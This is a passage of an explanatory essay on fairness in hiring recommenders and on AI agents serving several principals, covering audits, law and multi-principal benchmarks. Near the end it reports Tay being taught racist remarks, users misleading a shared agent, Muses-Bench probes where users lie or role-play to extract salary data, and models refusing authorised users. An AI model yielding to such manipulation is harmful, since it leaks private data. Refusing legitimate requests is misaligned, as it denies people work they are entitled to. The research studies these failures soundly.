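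Workers in Aomori were half a percentage point more likely to save any given template they saw under the new recommender than under the old one. This was surprising because the old recommender was designed to maximise such saves. The most likely explanation is variety, since the old recommender kept showing people templates they had already passed over and the new one did so less often.

One prefecture received the new method and one served as the control, so the evidence is much weaker than the large number of users suggests. If a new warehouse had opened in Aomori that month, or snow had closed roads in Iwate, the effect would have looked like the algorithm's. Sekiya and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rely on the usual statistical theory, which is for trials with many areas. Timee keeps the normal number of matches confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether an increase of nine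 a day is large.

The share of places filled did not measurably rise. It was already 84–85% before the test, which left less room for improvement than in the simulation. The month-long test may also have been too short, because workers build up their favourites gradually and their old ones still trigger notifications. In a simulated switch between the two methods, the average gain in job-finding was still growing after 75 rounds.

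Even a reliable increase in matches wouldn't rule out displacement, since some of the extra shifts may have gone to people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere that day. But one part of the problem is simpler on Timee than on most job boards. Employers accept whoever applies first, so an unfilled place usually means that no willing worker saw it in time.

Recommendations can also cause congestion outside hiring. When Chiang and colleagues simulated recommending every suitable New York high school programme to every eligible pupil, acceptance rates fell steeply, even for pupils whom the city had told they had at least a 99% chance. Pupils with few good programmes nearby lost the most. Capping the number of recommendations for each programme kept simulated acceptance rates at the target of 80% or more. Capped recommendations still influenced applications in the trial, where 16.4% of recipients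 applied to a recommended programme, compared with 10.5% of similar applicants without recommendations.

### When one candidate's interest matches everyone's

Congestion can lead to the same recommendation under the candidate-first view and the most-matches view. Suppose two equally good candidates want job X, which is worth 10 to each of them, and job Y is worth 8. Each employer will hire one person. If both candidates apply to X, each has a 50% chance of getting it, for an expected value of 5. If one applies to Y instead, that person gets 8 and the other gets 10. Applying to Y is better for that person because 8 is more than 5, and it also produces more matches because both jobs are filled.

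The views agree here because Y is worth more than half as much as X. If ten equal candidates compete for X, each can expect to gain only 1, so any job worth more than that is better. The worse the congestion, the more often a platform can help a candidate by directing them to a job with fewer applicants. Using Bied and colleagues' welfare index, Γ, would lead to the same recommendation, provided the platform updates each person's chance of success to reflect what it is showing everyone else.

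If Y is worth only 4, the views conflict. Separating the two candidates still gives the platform two matches instead of one, and raises the candidates' total gain from 10 to 14. But whoever goes to Y gets 4 and gives up an expected 5. The platform could draw lots for who sees X first. Each candidate's expected gain would then be 7, so both would have reason to accept the arrangement before the draw. Afterwards, the loser would still do better by applying to X, and might well find it on another site.

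Strong candidates have even less reason to cooperate. In the six-party example, Ana gets X however many people apply, so congestion gives her no reason to accept another job. Both views still lead to the same number of matches in this example, because advising each candidate separately and accurately produces assignment 1, which fills as many jobs as any market-wide plan could.

When there are fewer jobs than candidates, better recommendations can fill the jobs faster but can't provide one for every candidate. Suppose Hana and Ivo both want the only job at a bakery. It counts as one match whichever of them gets it. Each would want an adviser to help them beat the other, so a platform that serves both has to decide who sees the vacancy first.

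## What audits of hiring recommenders find

A platform could decide whether Hana or Ivo sees a bakery's vacancy first by predicting which of them the bakery would prefer. But if the bakery has nearly always hired men, the prediction may favour Ivo because he is a man. Candidates' habits can have a similar effect. If few women have applied for night shifts, a recommender may stop showing night shifts to women who would like them. Whether a platform should serve such preferences depends partly on whose they are, and several research teams have tried to find out by auditing systems that employers and job seekers use.

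### How to measure adverse impact

American auditors usually compare selection rates, the share of each group's applicants whom an employer or its software selects. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Adverse impact means that the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is too large to explain by chance. This test is commonly known as the four-fifths rule.

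Suppose a vendor's software screens 400 women and 400 men for two jobs.

| | Women recommended | Men recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 200 (40%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.67 for women |
| Office job | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 for men |
| Both jobs | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

The usual test for chance is

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

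where s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and s is the selection rate for both groups together. For the warehouse job, z is −0.2/0.05, or −4. Anything beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as significant. With ten applicants of each sex instead of 200, the same rates would give a z of only −0.9, and the difference could easily be luck.

Both jobs show adverse impact, but a report that combines their results shows perfect equality. The office's preference for women does not help a woman who wants the warehouse job.

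The four-fifths rule is a rough guide even for a single job. If a tool passes 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84, which meets the rule even though the tool rejects women four times as often as men. A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove illegal discrimination either. Under US federal law, an employer can defend a practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, and applicants can respond by pointing to an equally effective alternative that would do less harm.

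The rule's official status is also in doubt. It comes from guidelines that several federal agencies adopted in 1978, and one of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), plans to withdraw its part. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the agency aimed to make a final decision in November that would take effect in January 2027. The law firm Ogletree Deakins points out that such plans don't change existing law. Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into the statute in 1991, so those claims don't depend on the guidelines.

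### Identical men and women on Chinese job boards

The cleanest way to test for gender bias is to change a person's gender and nothing else. For *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) created 2,240 fictitious profiles on China's four largest job boards, in pairs that differed only in gender and name. The profiles covered 35 types of job on each board, four cities, and workers with three or 13 years of experience.

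Both profiles in a pair logged in at the same moment, and the researchers recorded their recommendations before either did anything else. They then logged in again every two weeks for eight weeks. On three of those visits, each profile applied to the top ten jobs on its list. Since the male and female profiles followed the same rule, differences in their behaviour could not explain differences in what the boards showed them. Between July 2020 and April 2021, the profiles received 177,320 recommendations.

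On average, 87.6% of the jobs on a pair's lists were the same. The table compares the jobs recommended to women and men, first among the jobs that only one of the pair saw and then across all recommendations.

| | Jobs only one of the pair saw | All recommended jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1.5% lower | 0.2% lower |
| Experience requested | 7.2% lower | 0.9% lower |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations more | 0.07 more |
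| Stereotypically male wording | 0.13 standard deviations less | 0.02 less |

For the last two rows, Zhang and Kuhn used earlier studies, two surveys and ChatGPT to score the 172 most common terms in the advertisements. Women saw more advertisements that mentioned patience, flexible hours, maternity leave, or a candidate's face and figure, while men saw more that mentioned leadership, night work and long travel.

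When a board made its first list for a new user, it had only the profile to use, and no recruiter had yet reacted to it. The gaps in experience, firm size and wording were already about as large in these first lists as over the whole experiment. The pay gap was about three quarters of its eventual size, though too imprecise to be statistically significant. The boards must therefore have been matching jobs to the user's gender, which is legal in China.

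Recruiters may have added to the difference later. The share of jobs that only one of the pair saw rose from 9.7% to 12.2% during the first two weeks, when recruiters could find and open the profiles but the fictitious workers did nothing. It had reached 17.6% by the last time the researchers collected lists. The gap in stereotypically female wording more than doubled over the experiment, probably because the profiles kept applying to whatever the boards suggested. None of the other gaps grew significantly.

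The experiment proves that the boards used gender, but it can't show whose behaviour shaped what they inferred from it. A board may train its matching system on years of applications and recruiters' responses, so the first list can reflect what earlier men and women applied for and whom earlier recruiters liked. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the gaps mainly to the software.

The gaps are small partly because each pair asked for the same narrow kind of job. This design would not detect a board steering women away from whole occupations before they state a goal. Zhang and Kuhn also point out that steering can look like choice, since women who see fewer jobs with night work will apply for fewer of them.

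### Danish recruiters with and without an algorithm

Employers and agencies also search for candidates, and a human usually makes the final choice. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) measured how much difference this makes at Jobindex, a Danish job portal. When a Jobindex recruiter opens a vacancy, the system recommends 100 candidates. The recruiter can review them before searching the database of more than 180,000 CVs, or skip them and search immediately.

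The data cover 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025, and recruiters checked the recommendations for 37,070 of them. For each month, Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which recruiters contacted the women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Algorithm alone, taking its top candidates | 0.70 |
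| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the recommendations | 0.85 |
| – those they contacted from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| – those they found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

The first row is hypothetical because Jobindex doesn't contact people automatically. It assumes the algorithm picked as many candidates as the recruiters actually contacted. The combination of recruiter and algorithm gave the most balanced lists, and most of the improvement came from the searches recruiters ran after seeing the recommendations. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recommendations influence how recruiters search, but they couldn't observe how.

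Recruiters also chose more evenly when they looked more closely. Among recruiters who skipped the recommendations, the ratio was 0.69 for the people they saw in search results and 0.81 for the people they contacted.

The result for the algorithm is surprising because Jobindex has hidden names, photographs and gender from its recruiters' search results since 2021. The algorithm compares the text of CVs and job advertisements, and it learned from how candidates had responded when recruiters contacted them. Kaya and Bogers suspect that it picked up recruiters' preferences from the years when they could still see a candidate's gender.

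The comparison between 0.81 and 0.85 is less reliable than it looks in the table. Recruiters chose when to check the recommendations, partly based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy looked, so the two sets of vacancies may differ. Kaya and Bogers describe the improvement as statistically significant, but they give its size as 0.063, while their own averages differ by 0.041. A trial that randomly hid the recommendations from some recruiters would test whether the recommendations caused the improvement.

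The ratio also compares the people contacted with everyone whose CV was available, whether or not they could do the job. An agency with many vacancies for electricians will contact more men even if it treats every electrician alike. But this can't be the whole explanation, because when Kaya and Bogers compared people within each of 87 job categories, recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men in 85% of them. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians, 0.87 for nurses and midwives, and 1.39 for executives and board members, where recruiters contacted women at a higher rate than men.

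More balanced lists didn't seem to make candidates less interested. Across vacancies, the ratio had a very weak positive correlation (0.067) with the share of contacted candidates who responded favourably. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired, so the study can't show whether employers were equally pleased.

### Equal totals in Barcelona

An agency can look balanced overall and still treat women worse in the better jobs. Galdón-Clavell audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies, dating from September 2017 to September 2022, at Barcelona Activa, the city agency whose analysts use TalentClue to search for candidates. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, so women were hired at about 93% of the rate for men. The difference was not statistically significant.

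The table shows the share of women and men whom the agency shortlisted for different kinds of vacancy.

| Vacancy | Women | Men | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men in low-paid and part-time work and worse in the rest. The middle salary band fails the four-fifths rule and the top band passes, but that difference matters little, because the ratios are close and both gaps are far too large to be chance. The agency also matched women to vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 lower on average than men's. Women's vacancies paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, so the salary gap doesn't arise only because women look for work in lower-paid industries.

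The audit can't establish whose preferences are responsible. An employer may have asked for something that fewer women have, an analyst may have chosen keywords that favoured men, or TalentClue may have ranked men higher. Nobody recorded whether analysts filtered by sex or age. The data don't include candidates' skills or experience, and gender is missing for 24% of candidates. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' own preferences can't explain the gap in full-time work, because analysts decided whom to match with each vacancy. But the men and women could still have differed in experience.

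Selection rates also leave out people who never enter the system. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the data include nobody of that age. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

An audit's results also depend on when it was done. The gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period the overall shortlisting rate halved, from roughly 18% to 9%, so tougher competition may explain the smaller gap as much as fairer treatment does.

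### One vendor's models at 156 employers

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained a much larger dataset from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. It covers 4.2 million applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The games measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and speed of thinking. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. Pymetrics recommended applicants whose play was similar enough to that of the employees.

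On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants. Employers made the final decision and could interview anyone. But a typical position attracted about 2,400 applications, and the researchers think employers very likely rejected most applicants the models didn't recommend.

Taken together, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from White applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test, as did the ratio in an earlier study by pymetrics' own researchers. Bommasani and colleagues then calculated a ratio for each position, as US guidelines require for an employer's jobs. Enough Black applicants had reported their race at 772 positions, and 82 of these (10.62%) showed adverse impact against them. That percentage is corrected for the chance findings expected when testing hundreds of positions, and the uncorrected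 figure is 17.6%.

The positions that showed adverse impact against Black applicants were popular, and received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants. If each group had been recommended for the affected positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have been recommended.

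The games contain no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from every model it built. Employers influenced a model mainly by choosing which employees it learned from. If those employees came mostly from one group, the model could have learned ways of playing that are more common in that group. Past hiring decisions would then be the source of the disparity. This explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

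The evidence is also limited because about 60% of applicants didn't report their race. The researchers had no independent measure of whether the games predict good work, and they didn't know whether pymetrics could have built equally useful models with less adverse impact. A court would want to know both before deciding that an employer had broken the law.

### Rejection by every employer

An applicant rejected by one employer can usually try another, but this helps less if the next employer uses the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when a person is not recommended for any position they apply to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

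Some people would be rejected from every position they applied to even if the decisions were independent. The researchers estimated how many by multiplying the positions' rejection rates. If three positions have rejection rates of 50%, 40% and 30%, the chance of being rejected from all three is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. With the average rejection rate of 41.8% at every position, the chance would be 3% for four applications and less than 0.02% for ten. These last two figures are rough, because people who apply to ten positions may choose more selective ones. The researchers' baseline uses each position's actual rate, and systemic rejection was more common than this baseline for every number of applications they examined.

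In a few cases, employers shared a model, so an applicant who failed at the first was bound to fail at the second. Forty-two models served more than one employer. More often, employers used different models that drew on the same game results. Applicants could play pymetrics' games only once every 330 days, and the company reused the results for each new application in that period.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that this pattern is distinctive to algorithmic hiring. They reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that the number of applicants ignored by every company was almost exactly what would be expected if each company had decided independently.

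However, that experiment used fictitious applicants designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers deciding independently would still tend to reject the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure applicants' quality. Their data show that rejections cluster on the same people, but not how much of the clustering comes from employers sharing a vendor. Following real applicants who face several vendors' tools would help measure this.

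Software allows a test that would be impossible with human recruiters. The researchers asked pymetrics to run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through its models as if they had applied for every job, and got usable results for 939 people and 495 models. Each of the 939 was recommended by at least 52 models, or about 11% of them.

Those 52 recommendations may be for jobs in another country or a different line of work. The researchers therefore ran a more realistic version, in which people could apply only to positions linked to their real choices through other applicants. For example, if somebody who applied where you did also applied to a bank, you could apply to the bank's model too. This gave each person 145 models on average, compared with the 1.2 they had faced in reality. People who picked at random from these needed 25 applications to bring the chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%,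 whereas ten would have been enough if the models had made independent decisions.

A vendor in this position knows which of its clients' models would recommend a given applicant, while the applicant has to find out by trial and error. The vendor could offer to show applicants the vacancies at those clients. Discrimination law is unlikely to require this, because the people whom every model rejects may have nothing in common except how they play the games.

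### Language models that read résumés

Many newer tools use language models to compare résumés with vacancies, and researchers test them by altering details that shouldn't matter. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, cite two audits from 2024 in which language models reproduced gender and racial disparities or changed hiring decisions in response to names. Their own test, at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, was more reassuring. They had language models write résumés for 100 invented candidates, then added signs of sex, age, disability, language or place of residence. Candidates' scores and places on the shortlist stayed within the test's tolerances. Results were borderline for how far candidates moved in the ranking and for the quality of the ranking. One of these results came from the unaltered résumés, so the added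 details can't have caused it. The company's staff designed the test and wrote about an example with only five vacancies, so it is weak evidence about hiring in general. Employers also can't assume that human review will correct a biased model. Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters improved on their algorithm, but they also cite research from 2025 in which biased recommendations from language models changed people's decisions.

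### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires annual bias audits, but few employers seem to publish one. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers in which only 5% had posted an audit, and 96% of the posted audits reported passing ratios. A missing audit isn't necessarily a breach, because employers have some discretion to decide whether the law covers them. But the city has done little to check. In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas the city's agency had found one. The agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose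 that they used AI, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement in general from the agency, which now has more money and staff (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026).

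Better enforcement wouldn't fix the problem of averages. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from all its clients and positions before calculating the ratios. The pymetrics models would pass under that method.

### The case for ignoring prejudice

Even if an audit traced a disparity to an employer's prejudice, a platform that maximises total welfare would ordinarily count the employer's satisfaction at avoiding a group as a gain like any other. Several philosophers who take preferences seriously have argued against counting it.

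The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, wanted social policy to satisfy people's preferences, but in a 1977 essay he excluded those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt another. This exclusion covers the preferences of a recruiter who enjoys turning immigrants away, but it is less clear that it covers those of a manager who bears nobody ill will and simply feels more comfortable with people of the same background.

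In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which concern what you get yourself, from external preferences, which concern what other people get. Suppose a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. If it counts votes for the pool from people who don't swim but admire swimmers, the swimmers' wishes in effect count twice. Counting external preferences can also leave a despised group with less because of what others think of it, which Dworkin saw as a failure to treat its members as equals.

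In hiring, wanting a competent baker is a personal preference, while wanting women to stay out of bakeries is an external one. The comfortable manager is harder to classify, because a preference about one's own colleagues looks personal. Dworkin discussed a white law student who would rather have white classmates, and argued that such a preference usually depends on external ones, because the student wouldn't have it without a view about which people deserve respect.

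American courts have reached a similar conclusion about customers. In the 1960s Pan American World Airways hired only women as cabin attendants and defended the policy by saying passengers preferred them. In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), a federal appeals court rejected the defence. It held that customers' preferences could matter only if the airline could not otherwise do its essential job of transporting people safely. In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), another appeals court ruled against a nursing home that had kept a Black nursing assistant away from a resident who wanted white carers. Courts have sometimes allowed employers to consider sex to protect patients' bodily privacy, but there is no such exception for race.

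A platform that learns from employers' clicks is in much the same position as Pan American, because it too serves its customers' preferences. One of the questions in *Mobley v. Workday* is whether a vendor is itself liable for doing this, but the employer can't defend a discriminatory choice by saying its clients or staff wanted it.

Ignoring prejudice can change who gets which job. In the six-party example, employer X values Chloe at 3. Suppose X would value her at 8 if it considered only her work. If the system counts the prejudice, assignment 3 has the highest total, 42, and Chloe gets Z, her last choice. If the system ignores it, the total for assignment 6 rises from 38 to 43, and Chloe gets X, her first choice. Much of the resulting loss falls on Ana, whose value drops from 9 to 4, and Ben, whose value drops from 10 to 6.

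The correction has no effect on the stability view, because X would still rank Chloe below Ana and Ben. Envy-freeness doesn't remove prejudice either, since Tomita and Yokoyama's test takes employers' preferences as given.

An employer's prejudice lowers a candidate's chance of being hired, so an accurate recommender will move that employer's vacancies down her list. This saves her wasted applications, but it also means that the employer never has to reject her, so its records show no rejection and an audit of its selection rates misses her. If a platform that acts for candidates ignores the prejudice, she wastes time applying to people who won't hire her. It would be better for the platform to leave her list accurate and deal with the employer directly, for example by checking how it treats similar applicants and refusing its business if the prejudice continues.

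### Whose values replace the employer's?

Critics can reply that a platform which discounts some preferences is imposing its own values. Somebody has to decide that X ought to value Chloe at 8, and X may know things about the job that the platform doesn't. An employer that avoids people with employment gaps may be prejudiced against parents and disabled people, or may have found that people with gaps leave sooner, and the platform would see the same clicks in both cases. A company that runs a job board has no obvious authority to sort its users' wishes into respectable and antisocial ones, and a large one that did so could influence hiring across a whole country.

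This objection is good against a platform that acts on its private moral opinions, but weak where legislators have already decided the question. A platform that refuses to learn an employer's racial preferences is enforcing a rule the employer must follow anyway. The objection is stronger where the law doesn't cover a preference, for instance one about accents or unfashionable universities in many countries. The platform should then at least tell employers which preferences it ignores, so that they can object or use another platform.

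Leaving every preference in isn't neutral either, because the choice of what to predict already gives some people's habits more influence than others'. Designers therefore can't avoid responsibility by saying the system only gives users what they want, though this doesn't entitle them to remove whatever preferences they dislike.

Removing a preference can be harder than identifying it. Zhang and Kuhn expect that the Chinese boards could reduce their gaps by no longer using gender. But pymetrics' games included no questions about race, and adverse impact still appeared. A vendor in that situation has to measure outcomes for each position and look for another model that predicts performance equally well with less disparity. In the United States it can't add points for a disadvantaged group, because the 1991 law forbids changing scores or cut-offs on employment tests according to race or sex.

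Some disparities arise without hostility from employers. A job board that shows women more jobs with flexible hours may be guessing correctly what most of them want. This helps women who want flexible hours but hides suitable jobs from those who would prefer night work and higher pay. Zhang and Kuhn suggest that boards ask candidates more about what they are looking for. A board that asks about hours and travel has much less reason to guess preferences from gender, and can serve both groups of women.

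## One AI agent serving several people

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It can ask people what they want instead of guessing from their clicks. An employer might use one to write job advertisements, talk to applicants and arrange interviews. Several people at the employer will probably give it instructions. If the hiring manager wants to offer a candidate more than the finance director wants to pay, the agent needs some way to decide whose preference to follow.

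### A weighted sum with rules

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write the problem as a formula. Of the actions open to it, the agent should pick the one with the highest value of

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

as long as the action obeys certain rules. U₁ measures how well the action serves the first principal, and w₁ is that person's weight. Rules on authority forbid the agent to grant one person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from somebody with more authority. Rules on access forbid it to reveal private information to anyone who isn't entitled to it. An action that breaks a rule is out, however high its score.

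Suppose Omar, a hiring manager, and Petra, a finance director, share an agent that is deciding what to offer a candidate.

| Action | Value to Omar | Value to Petra | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer €50,000 | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| Offer €44,000 | 6 | 8 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Wait for other applicants | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

With equal weights, the agent offers €44,000, and with more weight on Omar, it offers €50,000. If Petra has authority over pay and has set a €45,000 limit, the agent can't offer €50,000 whatever the weights are.

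Yang and colleagues treat the weights and the rules as inputs to the formula, so the employer or the vendor has to supply them, much as the designers of a job platform have to pick the number it maximises. Most of the five views are easy to restate as inputs. The job-seeker view puts all the weight on candidates, and the employer view puts it all on employers. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare gives everybody the same weight, and someone who wants the most matches does too, but counts each match as one. Fixed weights don't suit the fairness view, because it gives more weight to whoever is getting least. Stability works better as a rule that excludes every unstable matching.

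### Harsanyi's theorem

An agent needs a reason to add up people's utilities, and the best-known one is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, apply it to an agent with several principals. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make one principal better off without making another worse off. If the principals agree about how likely each outcome is, any Pareto-optimal policy must maximise a weighted sum of their expected utilities, with weights that stay fixed.

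Each policy can be drawn as a point on a graph, with Omar's expected utility on one axis and Petra's on the other. The agent can choose between two policies at random, which gives a point on the straight line between them, so the possible points form a shape with no dents. On the part of its edge where neither person can gain without the other losing, every point is the furthest the shape extends in some direction, and that direction gives the weights.

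The theorem rules out waste but doesn't determine which weights to use. In the six-party example, that leaves the choice of assignment almost entirely open, because each of the six has the highest weighted sum for some set of weights. Assignment 6 wins if only Chloe's and Z's gains count, assignment 5 wins if only Ben's and Z's count, and even the stable assignment wins if Ana's and X's count for enough. Picking the weights also means comparing gains between people, which was the main difficulty with maximising total welfare.

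### When principals disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result depends on the principals sharing the same beliefs. Critch (2017) worked out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* what a Pareto-optimal agent has to do when they don't. It must judge how well an action serves each person by that person's own beliefs. It must also update each person's weight over time, multiplying it by the probability that the person's beliefs assigned to what the agent has since observed, so people whose predictions come true gain influence.

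Critch and Russell illustrate this with two people who disagree about the colour of a cake they will share. The same numbers can be applied to Omar and another manager, Rosa, who both want a new recruit's time. Each values all of it at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Omar is 90% sure that their next advertisement will attract more than 100 applicants and Rosa is 90% sure that it won't, though neither cares about the number for its own sake.

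If the agent splits the recruit's time equally, each manager gets 20. If it instead promises all the time to whichever manager turns out to be right about the advertisement, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer the promise.

Critch's rule produces this outcome. The weights start at 0.5 each. If 150 people apply, the agent multiplies Omar's weight by 0.9 and Rosa's by 0.1, which gives 0.45 and 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling. Giving Omar all of the recruit's time then scores 27, against 20 for splitting it and 3 for giving it all to Rosa. If they had disagreed less, with Omar putting the chance at 60% and Rosa at 40%, his weight would rise only to 0.6, and splitting the time would still score higher, 20 to 18. A second correct prediction of the same kind would raise his weight to 0.69, just enough for him to get all of the recruit's time.

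The promise is efficient only according to the managers' own beliefs, which can't both be right. One of them will get 30 and the other nothing, whereas sharing would give them 40 in total. Whatever the true chance of a large response, at least one of them would have done better to share. Critch and Russell assume that the managers know each other's beliefs, still disagree, and stick to the agreement after one of them has lost. The last assumption may be the hardest to meet, since Rosa will want to renegotiate.

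In a system that serves both candidates and employers, a large employer will usually predict the market better than a candidate, because it has seen thousands of applications and the candidate perhaps a few dozen. An agent that followed Critch's rule would then probably give employers more and more weight, regardless of who needs the help.

### Why people might mislead a shared agent

The agent also has to find out what each person wants. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a robot helps someone without knowing their goals at first and learns by watching what they do. With one person the game is cooperative, because both work towards the same goal. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies the case of several people. The robot tries to maximise the total of everyone's payoffs, but each person still tries to maximise their own, so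 someone can gain by misleading the robot.

Suppose an agent decides what share of interviews should go to internal applicants by averaging what two managers appear to want. Omar wants 30% and Rosa wants 50%, so if both act honestly, the agent chooses 40%. If Rosa acts as though she wants 70%, the average becomes 50%, which is what she wants. Omar can respond by acting as though he wants 0%. If both keep adjusting, he ends up at 0% and she at 100%, and the average is 50% again. Rosa gets her way because she has more room to exaggerate, and the agent is wrong about what both managers want.

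Fickinger and colleagues point out that there is no general way to make honesty safe. They adapt a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which applies when people care little about the direct results of what they show the robot. In that case, a procedure that involves no chance can make honesty safe for everyone only if there are just two possible outcomes or one person decides alone. Roth similarly proved that no stable procedure makes honesty safe for both sides.

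People have less reason to lie about their preferences if they have to live with what they demonstrate. A follow-up, also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), considers three people voting on three options. If they only announce their votes, a dishonest vote could be worthwhile for a third of a voter's possible preferences. That share falls to a ninth if each voter also experiences the option they vote for and cares about that as much as the final result. In recruitment, a manager who has to interview everybody they call promising has a similar reason to be honest.

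The follow-up also discusses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from its conversations and released on Twitter in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist remarks, partly by sending it extreme messages. They had no reason to hold back, because they lost nothing by sending extreme messages.

An agent can learn too little even from people who behave honestly. Suppose two managers, Omar and Rosa, share an agent. Omar likes candidate A best, Rosa likes candidate C best, and both like candidate B almost as much. If they always pick their favourites, the agent never learns that B is the best compromise. In one design from Fickinger and colleagues, the robot carries out a particular choice only the first time a person makes it. This gives people a reason to make their second and third choices too, so the robot learns their whole ranking.

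### What Muses-Bench found

Most language models learn from conversations with a single user. Their input format has one place for the user's messages, so a developer who wants a model to serve five people usually puts all their messages there, labelled by name. Yang and colleagues built a set of tests called Muses-Bench to measure how well this works, and ran it on 26 models with simulated users in three scenarios.

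In the first scenario, users give instructions that may conflict. A chief executive might order a project stopped while an engineer asks to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. The model must list the instructions it accepts, then carry them out. In the second scenario, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database. It should answer the HR director and refuse the engineer, who may lie about having permission, apply pressure or try role-play. In the third, the model arranges a meeting by asking people when they are free.

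Yang and colleagues fixed the weights and rules for every scenario in advance. For meetings, for example, everyone's preferences count equally and the time must suit everyone required to attend. Muses-Bench therefore measures how well a model follows given rules. As the researchers say, it doesn't test whether a model can balance people's preferences when nobody has set the weights.

The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the models. The score in the first column falls when a model accepts an instruction it should refuse or refuses one it should accept.

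| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting private information | Serving authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
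| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 94.2 to 86.8, and Claude-Haiku-4.5 from 86 to 62. The conflict is probably only part of the explanation, though Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to it. The conflict tasks were apparently harder even without a conflict. When Yang and colleagues gave four models one person's request at a time, with nobody else's in view, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 still did 21 points worse on requests from the conflict tasks than on the others, and GPT-5.2 did 9 points worse.

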